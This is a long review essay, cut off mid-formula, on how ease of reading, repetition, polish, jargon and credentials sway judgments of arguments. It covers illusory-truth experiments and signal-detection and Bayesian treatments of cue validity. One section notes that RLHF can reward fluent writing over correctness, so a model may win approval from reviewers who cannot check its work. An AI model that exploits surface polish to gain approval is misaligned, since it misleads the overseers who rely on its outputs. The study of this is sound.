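# How fluency, polish and signs of authority affect human judgments of argument quality

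## Judging an argument that one cannot fully check

People often have to accept or reject an argument they cannot fully check because they lack the training, the time or access to the data. They then rely partly on features they can see at a glance, such as how smoothly the text reads, how sure the author sounds, whether it contains equations, and who wrote it. Psychologists have studied the effects of these features for decades, and the subject matters more in practice now that AI systems write fluent technical prose at almost no cost.

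A reviewer for a machine-learning conference might have two hours to judge a paper that presents a new training method, has forty pages of proofs in its appendix, and links to its code. Two hours is a realistic allowance. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, use it as their working figure for a proper review at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. At that rate, the 30,709 submissions of 2026 require about 184,000 hours of expert time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) assumes three hours for ICLR, another large conference. Journal reviewers seem to take longer. The older surveys collected in *A billion-dollar donation* give typical times of 5 to 8.5 hours, though these are the reviewers' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how much they work.

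None of these allowances comes near the time that checking takes. Editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed for *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023) said that refereeing a mathematics paper often takes several days or even weeks of work. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), Greiffenhagen recalls that two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. As for the code, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an expert needs at least several days to rebuild a machine-learning paper's experiments from scratch.

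Machines are reducing some of the time and effort that checking takes. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), AI agents replicated four papers in 1.2 to 13 hours per run. A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no referee has to follow the steps. But most papers are not written that way, and experiments still require computing power. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which 68 of the 133 results could not be fully reproduced within the available time or resources.

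The conferences' rules allow for this. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers that it does not expect them to verify every line, only to examine the core arguments closely enough to reach a high level of confidence. ICML, a third large conference, warns that establishing whether a paper has substantiated its claims is "often the most time-consuming part" of reviewing. ICML also asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where a 3 means that they are "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. One of the scientists whose comments appear in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does not regularly read code either, because it would take too much time. A reviewer with two hours must still score the paper's soundness, and has to base part of that score on something other than what they checked.

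### Truth, support and quality

The question "Is this paper right?" combines three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the argument supports it, and whether the work is good, meaning careful, original or useful. The answers can differ for the same paper.

A recent case in mathematics shows the difference between whether a conclusion is true and whether the argument supports it. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes submitting a long proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer replied that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain an error, that this one was unlikely to be an exception, and that Fukui should formalise the argument in Lean. Doing so exposed an unproved step. The manuscript had shown that certain expressions are not squares *as polynomials*, while the argument needed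 them never to take a square value. (The expression t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.) The theorem may well be true, but the manuscript did not prove it. The reviewer had not searched the proof for an error, but had predicted one from the record of similar submissions.

Reviewers can just as easily judge an argument's quality separately from its correctness. Greiffenhagen found that top mathematics journals now often ask a senior expert for a "quick opinion" on whether a paper's results would be important if the proofs were correct, and only then look for someone to check the proofs. ICML has reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, and reminds them that a modest paper can be perfectly sound.

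These criteria also differ in how well anyone can judge them at the time of the decision. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort ten common review criteria on this basis in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They rate only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable, because a reviewer can see from the manuscript what is missing. The evidence on technical soundness is "limited" in their rating, because deeper errors may surface only later. They find no reliable standard for originality, significance or clarity.

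Studies in this area measure different judgments under similar names. Some ask people to mark single statements as true or false, while others ask how convincing an explanation is or have reviewers grade a whole paper. A result about one of these judgments may not apply to the others. For instance, if clear prose raises a paper's overall grade, that need not be a mistake, since reviewers are supposed to grade partly on presentation. If the same prose raises the score for *soundness* while the proofs stay the same, the effect needs more explanation. Even then, the reviewers may not be making a mistake, because a clear paper is easier to check, and a reviewer who got further through the proofs has better grounds for confidence.

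### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of a text or its source that a reader can notice without checking whether the argument is correct. The cues in this literature fall into five kinds. Experimenters can study each kind by varying it while keeping the argument the same.

| Kind of cue | What the reader notices | How an experimenter can vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Familiar words, clear print, a statement met before | Substitute rarer words, fade the type, show the statement twice |
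| Confident tone | Flat assertions, few hedges | Add or delete "may" and "probably" |
| Technical content | Jargon, equations, scientific images | Insert an equation that does no work in the argument |
| Formatting and length | Headings, bullet points, sheer number of pages | Break the same text into sections, or pad it |
| Source | A name, credential, institution or journal | Put a different name on the same text |

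*Processing fluency* is the ease a reader feels when taking in information, which features of the text produce. *Polish* means finished presentation, such as smooth prose, tidy formatting and a complete-looking structure, so it covers both the ease of reading and formatting rows of the table. *Jargon* is the technical vocabulary of a group of specialists, and *mathiness* is mathematics that makes a claim seem rigorous without being closely tied to it. An *authority cue* is a sign of expertise or standing, and most of these cues belong in the table's last row.

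The kinds of cue overlap in practice. An equation makes a page look technical and also slower to read, so adding one changes two cues at once, possibly in opposite directions. An equation is only a cue if the reader just notices that it is there, but a reader who follows the derivation is checking the argument.

Using cues can be reasonable, because careful researchers may also write carefully, and a cue can then carry information about the work. *Cue validity* is how well a cue separates sound work from unsound work in a given environment.

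### Discrimination and bias

Suppose a conference receives 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, and its reviewers accept 60 of the sound papers and 30 of the unsound. Suppose also that polish wins over some reviewers whatever a paper's content, so that polishing any group of 100 papers gets ten more of them accepted. These figures are invented, but they show why the question "does polish raise acceptance?" is too coarse.

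| Who polishes | Sound: accepted / rejected | Unsound: accepted / rejected | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Everybody | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Only authors of unsound papers | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Only authors of sound papers | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 1.05 | 0 |

*Discrimination* is a judge's ability to tell sound work from unsound work. *Bias* is a general tendency to accept or to reject. The two measures come from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first built for the study of perception. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, set out the formulas for true and false headlines, and they apply to papers without change. Let H be the share of sound papers that the judge accepts ("hits")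 and FA the share of unsound papers that the judge accepts ("false alarms"). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. A d′ of zero means that the judge does no better than chance. A positive c means a leaning towards rejection, a negative c a leaning towards acceptance. Equal gaps in percentage points do not generally give equal d′. Accepting 90 sound and 60 unsound papers also leaves a gap of 30, but d′ is then 1.03.

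When every paper is polished, reviewers become more lenient but no worse at telling sound papers from unsound ones. They accept ten more unsound papers, and the sound share of accepted papers falls from 67% to 64%, but a stricter threshold would undo the change. When only the unsound papers are polished, reviewers become worse at telling them apart, and no threshold restores that ability. Reviewers respond to polish in the same way in every row, but the rows differ in which papers are polished. An experiment that measures only the reviewers' response therefore cannot show how much damage polish does in a real conference.

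A study also has to include both sound and unsound arguments, and the researchers have to know which is which. If participants see only weak arguments and rate the decorated ones higher, the decoration may have led them to mistake weak arguments for sound ones, or it may have raised their ratings of all arguments, sound or not.

### Reading the experiments

Most of the stronger evidence comes from experiments with random assignment. In a typical experiment on surface cues, one group reads a plain version of an argument, another reads a decorated version, and chance decides who is in which group. Without random assignment, a comparison of polished and unpolished papers mixes the effect of polish with the effects of everything else that careful authors do differently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used random assignment in a study of a related question, in which five evaluators tried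 to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an AI agent. If the evaluators had chosen the papers themselves, they might have kept the easy ones for one method, and the comparison would have reflected their choices.

An *effect size* expresses how large a difference is. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. If readers of the polished version give a paper 6.5 out of 10 on average, readers of the plain version give it 6.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. The variant g includes a correction for small samples. Both are unrelated to d′. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If we pick one reader at random from each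 group, the reader of the polished version gives the higher score about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. With a d of 0.2, this happens about 56 times in 100.

Statistical significance concerns whether chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one observed. With thousands of participants, even a trivial difference can be significant. With few participants, chance produces some large differences, and journals tend to publish them. This is why *replication* is important, in which researchers run a study again with new participants, preferably more of them. A failed replication does not prove the first result wrong, since the materials or the people may have differed, but a finding that several larger studies cannot reproduce deserves little weight.

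### Language models and alignment research

Some of the evidence concerns text written by *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then write and answer in natural language. Developers then train these models further on human approval, most commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique in use at all the leading labs. In a typical version, the model produces several answers to a request, and people rate or rank them. Developers use these judgments to build a reward function, a formula or second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher.

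Human ratings let developers train a model for qualities such as helpfulness, which nobody can define formally. The training also rewards whatever the raters respond to. It rewards correctness when raters check an answer and find it correct, but if they cannot check and prefer the answer that reads well, it rewards good writing instead.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems act as intended and on showing that they do, which is the harder part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious damage. They rely instead on substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone then has to judge how much these reveal about the powerful system. The paper classes such judgments as *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear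 evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems already do some of this research, so human reviewers may face an argument they cannot fully check, written by a system whose training rewarded it for winning approval.

Whether this is a concern depends on how much surface cues affect judgment, which readers they affect, and whether they mislead those readers, making them worse at telling sound work from unsound. A large effect on students reading outside their subject might or might not disappear among specialists. Higher ratings for polished text do not by themselves show that the cues mislead.

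## Theory: why surface cues influence belief and when they are informative

A surface cue can sway readers because they mistake a feeling about the text for evidence about its claim, or because they reasonably rely on a cue that tends to accompany sound work. Psychological theories explain how cues influence belief. Basic probability shows that whether this influence helps or harms depends on how common the cue is in sound work compared with unsound work.

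### How ease becomes belief

A paragraph can be easy to follow because its argument is coherent, but also because the print is clear or the topic is familiar. *Feelings-as-information theory* holds that people notice the ease much more readily than its cause, and use it to answer whatever question they have in mind. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains that ease feels much the same whether it comes from the text, the reader or the surroundings, so readers have to guess at the cause, and the question they are asking suggests a guess. Someone who wonders whether they have seen a statement before knows that familiar things are easier to read, and concludes that they have seen it, while someone who wonders whether the statement is true concludes, by a similar rule, that it is.

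The ease or difficulty of processing information stops affecting people's judgments when they notice that it has an irrelevant cause. In one experiment that Schwarz cites, people who realised that a poor font had made a text hard to read stopped holding the difficulty against what the text described. People also give ease of recall more weight when it occurs despite music they believe is distracting.

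Schwarz lists five questions people ask when judging whether a claim is true: whether others believe it, whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent, whether evidence supports it, and whether its source is credible. People can consider the details of each, or they can rely on how easy the claim is to process, which favours acceptance on all five. Schwarz describes a study by Weaver and colleagues that shows how relying on ease can mislead people about the first question. Participants watched a group discussion and estimated how many people shared an opinion that came up in it. Their estimates were 57% after hearing the opinion once, 72% after hearing it from three speakers, and 67% after hearing one speaker say it three times. One speaker's repetition raised the estimate two-thirds as much as hearing three separate speakers did, though it is hardly evidence of wide agreement.

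The link between ease and judged truth can change, however. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which Unkelbach reversed it. During training, one group saw obviously true statements in easy-to-read colours and obviously false ones in hard-to-read colours, while a second group saw the opposite. Afterwards, the second group judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. The reversal carried over when the ease came from repetition instead of colour. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make a statement seem more fake when researchers ask about fakeness. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found that the effect of ease depends on whether the source of the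 ease matches the kind of judgment.

### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* addresses two questions that feelings-as-information theory does not answer, namely why a professor's name persuades people and when readers look past such a name to the argument. In this model, people can change their minds by thinking through the arguments (the *central route*) or by relying on something that accompanies the message, such as an expert's name (the *peripheral route*). Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* makes nearly the same distinction, between *systematic* processing of the content and *heuristic* processing, which applies simple rules such as "experts are usually right".

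Chaiken (1980) describes a trade-off between simple rules and careful thinking. Rules save effort but are less reliable, so people can be expected to use them when little depends on being right. Careful thinking also requires enough knowledge and time (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). Both models therefore predict that readers rely on cues most when they lack the motivation or ability to check the argument.

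*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the prediction about motivation on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recorded proposal to make seniors pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. Some were told that the change might take effect the following year, and others that it was ten years away. Some heard eight strong arguments supported by statistics, while others heard eight weak ones that relied on quotations and personal opinion. The researchers attributed the underlying report to either a high-school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Attributing it to the commission significantly increased agreement only among students whom the exam would not affect. Argument quality had a larger effect on the agreement of students who might have to take the exam.

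Chaiken had found a similar pattern by varying how likable the speaker was and whether the message contained six arguments or two. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that a reader can count arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself work as a surface cue. They therefore kept the number constant at eight.

These results apply only partly to a reviewer, because the students could judge the arguments once they had a reason to. A reviewer with two hours to read forty pages of proofs may care a great deal and still be unable to check them. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) is closer to this case. When the task mattered and the message was clear, people could judge the message by its arguments alone. But if the arguments are ambiguous, a credible source can influence how even a careful reader evaluates them.

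Time pressure should be an easy way to test the prediction about ability. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, used it to study the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a statement truer when they meet it again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect across 182 studies. Nadarevic and colleagues expected hurried people to rely more on repetition. In the first of their three experiments, one group had 650 milliseconds to call each statement true or false, and the other had no time limit. Overall, participants called 61% of repeated statements and 51% of new ones true, and the deadline did not change this gap. Across the three experiments, the data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it strengthened the effect of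 repetition.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues had earlier found the predicted difference, but it was small. Repetition raised ratings on a seven-point scale by 1.1 points among people who were trying to be accurate and had nothing else to remember, and by 1.4 points among people who answered intuitively while memorising a string of letters.

Nadarevic and colleagues prefer a single-process explanation, in which a statement seems true if it calls up many memories that fit together. Repetition and knowledge both add to these memories. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) also argue for one route to persuasion instead of two, and treat a credential as evidence for a conclusion, much as an argument is. The two-route models may still be right about credentials, and results from trivia judgments made in under a second may not apply to reviewers who spend two hours on a paper. But giving reviewers more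 time may not weaken the effect of fluency unless they use the time to check the paper.

### How much a cue should count

If polish is a kind of evidence, one can ask how far it should change a reader's mind. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

odds that a polished paper is sound = odds that any paper is sound × (share of sound papers with polish ÷ share of unsound papers with polish)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a conference receives 100 sound and 100 unsound papers, and 80 of the sound papers and 40 of the unsound ones are polished. The likelihood ratio is 2. Of the 120 polished papers, 80 are sound, so a polished paper has a 67% chance of being sound. The table compares this with two other invented cases. Its last column gives the discrimination of a reader who accepts every polished paper and rejects the rest.

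| Polish among sound / unsound papers | Chance that a polished paper is sound | Chance that an unpolished paper is sound | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 67% | 25% | 1.09 |
| 95% / 95% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% / 90% | 44% | 75% | −0.76 |

If 95% of both sound and unsound papers are polished, polish doesn't help a reader tell them apart. If polish is more common among unsound papers, the reader should count it against a paper. How much a reader should trust a polished paper also depends on how many papers are sound overall. Suppose 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones are polished, but only a quarter of all papers are sound. Polish then raises the chance that a paper is sound from 25% to 40%, so a reader can be right to think better of the paper and still right to reject it, because it is more likely to be unsound.

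Reber and Unkelbach apply the same theorem to statements that people have encountered before. They conclude that people are justified in taking fluency as a sign of truth as long as most of those statements are true. They assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. Suppose this share is 90%, and people call 60% of the statements true, close to the 58.7% that Unkelbach and Stahl measured among 71 students. People are then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

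This result is weaker than it sounds, because someone who called a random 60% of the statements true would also be right 58% of the time. Someone who called them all true would be right 90% of the time. In this calculation, fluency only makes people more likely to accept statements, which improves accuracy when most statements are true. It does not help them tell true statements from false ones.

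A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper offered a calculation covering all possible statements. It assumes that only 1 in 1,000 statements is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. A fluent statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach take this to show how much their conclusion depends on which statements are counted. But fluency is an excellent cue here because it raises the chance of truth from 0.1% to 25%, even though most fluent statements are false.

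Fluency is informative in this sense only if true statements tend to be more fluent than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach give some reasons to expect this. The Cheops pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and coherent material is easier to process. They concede that advertisers and political campaigners can exploit the link by repeating falsehoods.

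*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested whether true statements feel easier than false ones, in five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. Correct calculations also seemed easier than incorrect ones, both to read and to listen to. These results could explain how people learn to associate ease with truth. But when people did not know whether a statement was true, its actual truth made no difference to how legible it seemed, which suggests that ease is a poor guide to claims they cannot check.

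Repetition may be a better guide, depending on the source. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, model a source that usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. In a simplified version, suppose the source is three times as likely to make any given true statement as any given false one, and chooses independently each time. If it has many statements to choose from, the odds that a statement is true roughly triple each time it appears. If the source favours falsehoods, each appearance should lower belief instead. If the source never erred, one appearance would show that the statement is true, and repetition would add nothing.

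To test the model, the researchers showed 4,947 people news headlines, some of them repeatedly. Three-quarters of the headlines were true for one group and three-quarters were false for the other. The 2025 version of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that repetition had a substantially smaller effect in the mostly false environment, where a majority of participants showed no effect. In a further experiment with 2,484 Americans, repeating real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden did not increase belief in them among participants who distrusted the speaker (*Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians*).

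Some evidence also counts against this account. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, found that the illusory-truth effect persisted amid heavy advertising, which people have good reason to distrust, but was absent when people focused on accuracy.

### What polish costs

How common polish is in sound and unsound work depends partly on how hard each kind of author finds it to produce. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of *costly signalling* in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. On this theory, a signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to acquire.

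Suppose that getting a paper accepted is worth ten days' work to its author. An author whose paper is sound can polish it in four days, because the argument is already in order. An author whose paper is unsound would need fourteen, because every attempt at a clean write-up runs into the gap in the proof. If polish secures acceptance, only the first author will polish, so readers can treat polish as a sign of soundness. Now suppose that a writing tool cuts the time to one day for both. Both authors polish, and readers learn nothing from it. Polish was informative before because the unsound paper took too long to polish to be worth the work. Effort alone is not enough, since if polishing took eight days for everyone, both authors would still do it and readers would learn just as little.

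Polish can also be informative when nobody intends it as a signal, if careful researchers also write carefully. A tool that writes the sentences weakens this link too. If researchers with weak papers use the tool more, perhaps because their content is not good enough to be accepted by itself, polish becomes a warning sign. Researchers have measured such a reversal in scientific writing since AI tools became common. The economist Paul Romer had already applied similar reasoning to equations, comparing the result to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from "lemons".

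Other cues vary in how hard they are to produce. Anyone can easily add headings. A position at a famous university is hard to get, but it reflects the author's past work more than the paper at hand. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid arguments, so its acceptance of a proof is a check on the argument itself, provided that the formal statement matches the claim.

### Telling a reasonable use of cues from a mistake

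Relying on a cue can look like an error in an experiment even when it works well in ordinary life. This is because, as Reber and Unkelbach point out, most experiments deliberately remove any link between earlier exposure and truth.

A better test compares the weight readers give a cue with how well the cue predicts quality in the environment where they normally work. For example, if 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound papers are polished, seeing polish should raise a reader's estimate that a paper is sound from 50% to 67%. A reader who goes up to 90% is relying on polish too much, and one who stays at 50% is ignoring useful information. Researchers rarely have the figures for this comparison, and Reber and Unkelbach found little research on the correlation between fluency and truth in the real world.

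Reasonable readers should also adjust when a cue's validity changes. Unkelbach's participants adjusted, as did many of those who saw mostly false headlines. But Unkelbach trained people on statements they already knew to be true or false. Reviewers seldom learn which of the papers they accepted were wrong, so they could keep trusting polish for years after it stops being informative.

A cue should also lose its influence once the reader has better evidence. Someone who has followed every line of a proof has no reason to consider the typeface when judging whether the proof is correct. In their third experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues included easy statements that most people knew enough to judge. Repetition still made people more likely to call these statements true, but the effect was smaller than for difficult statements.

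## Experiments on ease of reading and repetition

Theories of fluency predict that a statement will seem truer if it is easier to take in. The simplest way to make a statement easier to take in is to show it twice, and most of the experiments have done this.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and few college students would have known the answers. One, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." People rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing in every session and others in only one. They became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether they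 were true or false, but their ratings did not change for the others.

Later researchers have mostly run the experiment in a single day. People first read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. A few minutes later they judge the truth of a longer list, in which half the statements are old and half are new. The illusory truth effect is the difference in truth ratings between the old statements and the new ones.

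### How large the effect is

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of how repetition affects whether people judge a statement to be true. People rated the same statement as truer the second time they encountered it than the first (d = 0.39). At the final test, they also rated repeated statements as truer than new ones (d of about 0.5).

Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, doubted that anyone could calculate such an average properly. Calculating an effect size requires a standard deviation, and 23 of the 51 studies had not reported one, so Dechêne and colleagues had estimated the missing values from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis, but they concluded that it was impossible for the literature as a whole and catalogued the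 studies instead. Of the catalogued studies, 96% reported a significant effect, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published.

Ye and colleagues ran a new meta-analysis of 366 effect sizes from 31,184 participants. The average effect was g = 0.57 before correction for publication bias. But small studies showed larger effects than big ones, a pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers therefore fitted a line relating each effect to its study's imprecision and used it to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. This lowered the estimate to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

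They too had to fill in missing data, including 136 standard deviations. When they repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values, the estimate ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. This largely answers the objection about missing data, provided the unreported values resemble the reported ones. The correction for unpublished studies is less certain, because the method becomes less accurate when results vary as much as they do here. I would be surprised if repetition had no effect, but I wouldn't rely on the second decimal place of the estimate.

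*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) describes a public collection of individual answers from experiments on repetition. These data give a more concrete estimate than effect sizes do of how often repetition changes people's answers. According to *An overview of TED*, a running analysis of 56 studies, repetition multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by 1.79. Someone who calls a new statement true half the time would call a repeated one true 64% of the time. When people answer on a rating scale, repetition raises their ratings by about 8% of the scale's length, or a little under half a point out of six. The same analysis gives an effect size (g) of 0.70, but it includes only studies with open data and doesn't correct for unpublished ones.

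The effect also varies a good deal from person to person. If this variation follows a bell curve, as the database's statistical model assumes, about one person in five in a typical experiment shows no effect or the opposite effect.

### When repetition matters more or less

Ye and colleagues compared studies that used different procedures. The table gives the average effect of repetition under some of these procedures, including figures from their supplement for when people learn that a statement is false.

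| Circumstances of the first meeting | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People do an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| The statement is a news headline | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| The statement is an opinion or marketing claim | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
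| A label marks the statement as false | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| The source is known to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
| People learn after the first phase that the statement is false | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |

Repetition has little effect on people who judged a statement's truth when they first encountered it. They may have recalled what they knew about the subject, or they may remember their first answer and repeat it. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements would be false had no detectable effect, but specific feedback reversed the effect of repetition. The last rows rest on few results (seven for the delayed feedback and five for the labels), and studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others as well.

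Exact wording does not seem to matter, since paraphrased statements showed at least as large an effect as identical ones. The effect also did not differ reliably between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore mainly makes people more inclined to judge statements true, whether or not they are, rather than changing how well people tell true statements from false ones.

Across studies, the share of true statements made no difference to the effect of repetition, which conflicts with the idea that people adjust to their surroundings. However, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* found that repetition mattered much less where most headlines were false. That experiment deserves more weight on this point because it randomly assigned people to see different shares of false headlines.

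### Ease without repetition

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but people may also remember the statement or take its return as a sign that others believe it. To isolate ease of reading, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed each statement once and varied the colour of the print. According to Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, people called statements in black on white true more often than chance would predict, and statements in yellow on white about as often as chance. Both patterns held whether or not the statements were true. The effect was small, with a d of 0.13, roughly a third of the corrected figure for repetition.

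Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) proposed that a clear statement seems especially true after several faint ones because the change is surprising. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested the effects of contrast and of sudden changes in contrast in two online experiments, one of them preregistered. They also varied how many faint or clear statements appeared in a row. Neither contrast nor a sudden change in it affected judgments of truth. When they combined their results with those of the published studies, the overall effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

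The replication failed even though people read the high-contrast statements faster, which shows that the manipulation worked. Faster reading may not produce a noticeable feeling of ease, and people may have recognised that the colour of the print was irrelevant. But the result makes it harder to explain the illusory truth effect by ease alone. It fits better with the view that repetition works through memories of the content, which colour does not change.

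Rhyme makes a sentence easier to process without changing how clearly it is printed. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 30 experiments, includes a study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than non-rhyming versions. For instance, they rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" above the same saying with "unmasks" as its last word. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Replacing the final word of a well-made saying can spoil more than its rhyme, which is a weakness of this kind of comparison.

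The evidence that concrete wording makes claims more believable is weaker. An early study reported that people believe trivia more readily when the wording is concrete, for example when a sentence describes someone counting bridges in Hamburg instead of stating that Hamburg has many. A preregistered replication tested this twice and found effects of only 0.08 and 0.11, relative to how much the difference in belief between the two wordings varied from person to person. Both effects were smaller than the original, and both confidence intervals included zero.

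### Needlessly long words

Oppenheimer (2006) used whole passages, which are closer to what a reviewer reads. In the first of five experiments, Stanford students read personal statements from applicants to graduate programmes in English literature. Some students read versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. These students found the statements harder to understand and were less willing to admit the applicants.

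A thesaurus can also produce the wrong word, so the students may have been reacting to bad writing rather than difficulty. Oppenheimer therefore replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers judged the author of the simpler version to be more intelligent. Readers also rated the author of a passage by Descartes more highly when they read the simpler of two translations.

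The last two experiments kept the wording the same and varied how easy the text was to read. Readers rated an author as less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font. But when the printer had obviously run low on toner, they overcompensated and rated the author as more intelligent. These results broadly fit feelings-as-information theory.

These studies give writers a good reason to avoid needlessly long words, though technical jargon can impress readers even when it slows them down. They do not show that simple prose makes an argument seem sound, because the students rated applicants and authors rather than arguments. Someone who always chooses the longest synonym may well deserve a lower rating as a writer.

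### Hard-to-read type as an aid to thinking

If easy text makes people accept claims too quickly, difficult text might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) tested this with questions that invite a wrong answer. The best known says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Among 40 Princeton students, 90% of those who read three such questions in a normal font made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, faint font.

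Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled data from the original experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. The fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they helped people reason better.

Evidence is mixed on whether making text harder to read helps people remember it. Geller, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, discuss Sans Forgetica, a font with slanted, broken letters that was designed to improve memory. Several studies found that it worked no better than ordinary fonts. In Geller and colleagues' own first experiment, 216 students decided whether strings of letters were words and then took a surprise memory test. They remembered heavily blurred words better than clear ones, but slight blurring did not help in the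 same way. Earlier work suggests that such benefits disappear when people expect a test. Even a real benefit for remembering words would not show that hard-to-read text helps people notice a gap in a proof.

### Whether knowledge protects

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. They used statements that contradicted common knowledge, and checked afterwards what each participant knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition only sways people who do not know the answer.

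They then asked which comes first, knowledge or fluency, by comparing two models. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they rely on fluency, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither. The probability of calling a false statement true is then

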